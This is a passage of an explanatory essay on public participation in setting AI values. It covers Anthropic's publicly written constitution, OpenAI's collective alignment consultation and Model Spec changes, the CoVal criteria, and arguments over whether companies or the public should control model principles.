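The first statement ranks higher despite having fewer supporters. This scoring method protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it gives individuals unequal influence. For the first statement, one person in the smaller group who changes their vote moves the score four times as far as someone in the larger group would. The method also removes divisive proposals, such as a statement that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, which failed because the two groups disagreed about it.

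The organisers had to make choices at every step as they merged the statements that passed into 75 principles and rewrote these as instructions for a judging model.

| Step | What participants did | What the organisers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Accepted an invitation | Which country to recruit from and which characteristics to balance |
| Proposals | Wrote statements | What question to ask and which examples to show |
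| Moderation | Nothing | Which statements were hateful, irrelevant, repetitive, unclear or technically infeasible |
| Voting | Agreed, disagreed or passed | How to measure consensus and how much to require |
| Merging | Nothing | Which statements expressed the same idea, and the final wording |
| Training | Nothing | The judging model, the prompts and the training method |
| Use | Nothing | Whether to put any of the principles into a product |

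Some of this discretion is hard to avoid. Unless someone merges repeated statements, an idea that 20 people propose gets 20 times the weight, as the example about kindness showed. But an organiser who merges two slightly different statements can remove the difference between them, and participants never voted on the finished list. Ruling out "technically infeasible" statements gives the developer more discretion, because outsiders can rarely check what is feasible.

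The public's principles and the constitution Anthropic wrote had about half their values in common. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who talked with them found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the publicly written constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, while the two models reflected similar political views. These results are evidence against the worry that public input would make a model less capable. They don't show that the model behaved as the 1,000 participants wanted, because the tests didn't collect the participants'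 opinions of it.

The experiment had little direct effect on Anthropic's products. The company kept its own constitution, but when it trained Claude 3 in 2024, it added one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights.

### What did later consultations change?

OpenAI's 2025 consultation, called collective alignment, asked people to judge answers rather than propose principles. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. A third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects, ranked four answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the prompts and didn't ask participants to read the Model Spec.

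The company then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it seems, because the model had already learned from human preferences and its rankings might have matched participants' fairly often whatever the Spec contained.

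OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and kept the drafts that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. For example, participants seemed to want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But one person couldn't read every response from a much larger group.

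OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting some aside. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. It did not adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political messages tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI also said that proposed changes were less likely to succeed if they affected rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that users and developers can't override.

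OpenAI listed several weaknesses of its own process. The sample was small, the prompts shaped the feedback, and people judged examples without weighing wider consequences. The many automated steps might make the result seem less legitimate. The company also never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released more of what the same participants had contributed. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, had asked them to rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and to add criteria of their own. After removing unclear or irrelevant contributions, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. When they used the full set to score an answer, each criterion it met contributed

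average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The fourth root stops popular criteria from overwhelming the rest, but it gives some individuals a lot of influence. Only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. If she gave it 10, it contributed 10 points, as much as a criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average.

A shorter version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to include relevant Islamic context and another was to leave out religious commentary unless the user wanted it. The shorter version left out both. Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

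They also tested the criteria on new answers with 982 people, 297 of whom hadn't taken part before. People preferred the higher-scoring answer in a pair a little over 60 percent of the time. The criteria therefore help predict preferences, but they are a poor substitute for asking a particular person. The researchers released the criteria for studying disagreement and diagnosing models' behaviour, and described them as the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

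### Is a say over the data enough?

In all these projects, people could influence some of the material but not the purpose or design of the model. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that this falls short of collective control. People who supply data usually have little say over how a developer uses it, and a few decision-makers still choose what the system is for and what counts as success.

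Suppose 10,000 raters have equal influence over which answers score highly, but the developer also rewards the model for keeping people in conversation. The raters have no say over that reward and may not know it exists. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a commitment not to optimise for revenue or for time on its products that doesn't benefit users. That is welcome, but OpenAI wrote the commitment and can change it.

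Bachmann and colleagues identify a series of decisions in which everyone affected should have a say. The first is whether to build a system for a given use. Others are which data to collect, how to label it and combine conflicting labels, what kind of model to build, and what to train it to do. They propose analysing each decision with social choice theory, and treating the finished system as a voting rule that turns people's preferences into behaviour. One could then ask whether different opinions in any given consultation would have produced a different model.

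Most people have no view on the technical details of a model's architecture, but Bachmann and colleagues argue that people can still care about its consequences, such as how much energy the model uses or how easily anyone can explain its answers, and that civil society organisations or regulators could represent them. Some groups may deserve more weight on some decisions, and the researchers would let the public settle those weights too, perhaps through a council advised by experts. Somebody would still have to decide how to choose the council, which again raises the question of whether a lottery or quota is fair. The proposal is a framework for analysis and includes no worked-out institution or trial, so it gives no evidence of what such control would cost or whether people would use it.

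### The case for company control

One reason for developers to keep the final decision is coherence. OpenAI wants the rules in its Spec to fit together, and points out that nobody can keep all of a model's possible behaviours, its training and their consequences in mind at once. Votes on separate questions can easily produce rules that conflict, as the criteria about Senegal did. This is a good argument for skilled editors, but editors can make a text consistent without choosing its aims.

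Safety is a stronger reason. Someone ranking four answers to one prompt sees what a single user would receive, and has no reason to consider what would happen if a million people made the same request. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether looser rules could enable mass political manipulation, and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. Such risks can justify rejecting a popular proposal. However, the company judging the risk has its own interests. One of the three goals at the start of the Spec is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", which could make the company more cautious about whatever attracts bad publicity.

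When the company writes the principles, it is also clear who is responsible. If a panel had written a rule that led to harm, the company could blame the panel, much as Coyne feared with raters. A published text lets outsiders tell intended behaviour from a fault, and OpenAI presents the Spec partly as a tool for accountability. But outsiders can do little if the company dislikes their criticism. They also lack an agreed standard for judging such documents. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on how to write them.

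OpenAI adds that most of the Spec is defaults that users and developers can change, so the company's choices bind people less than they seem to. This helps a user who wants blunter answers, but not people who never use the model and are still affected by its answers. Users and developers also can't change the fixed rules, where public input was least likely to succeed.

A company could accept all of these reasons and still decide, before consulting people, how much their input will count. It could announce in advance which rules are open to change and how much support would change them, reserve a veto for specified safety risks, and show participants the final wording before adopting it.
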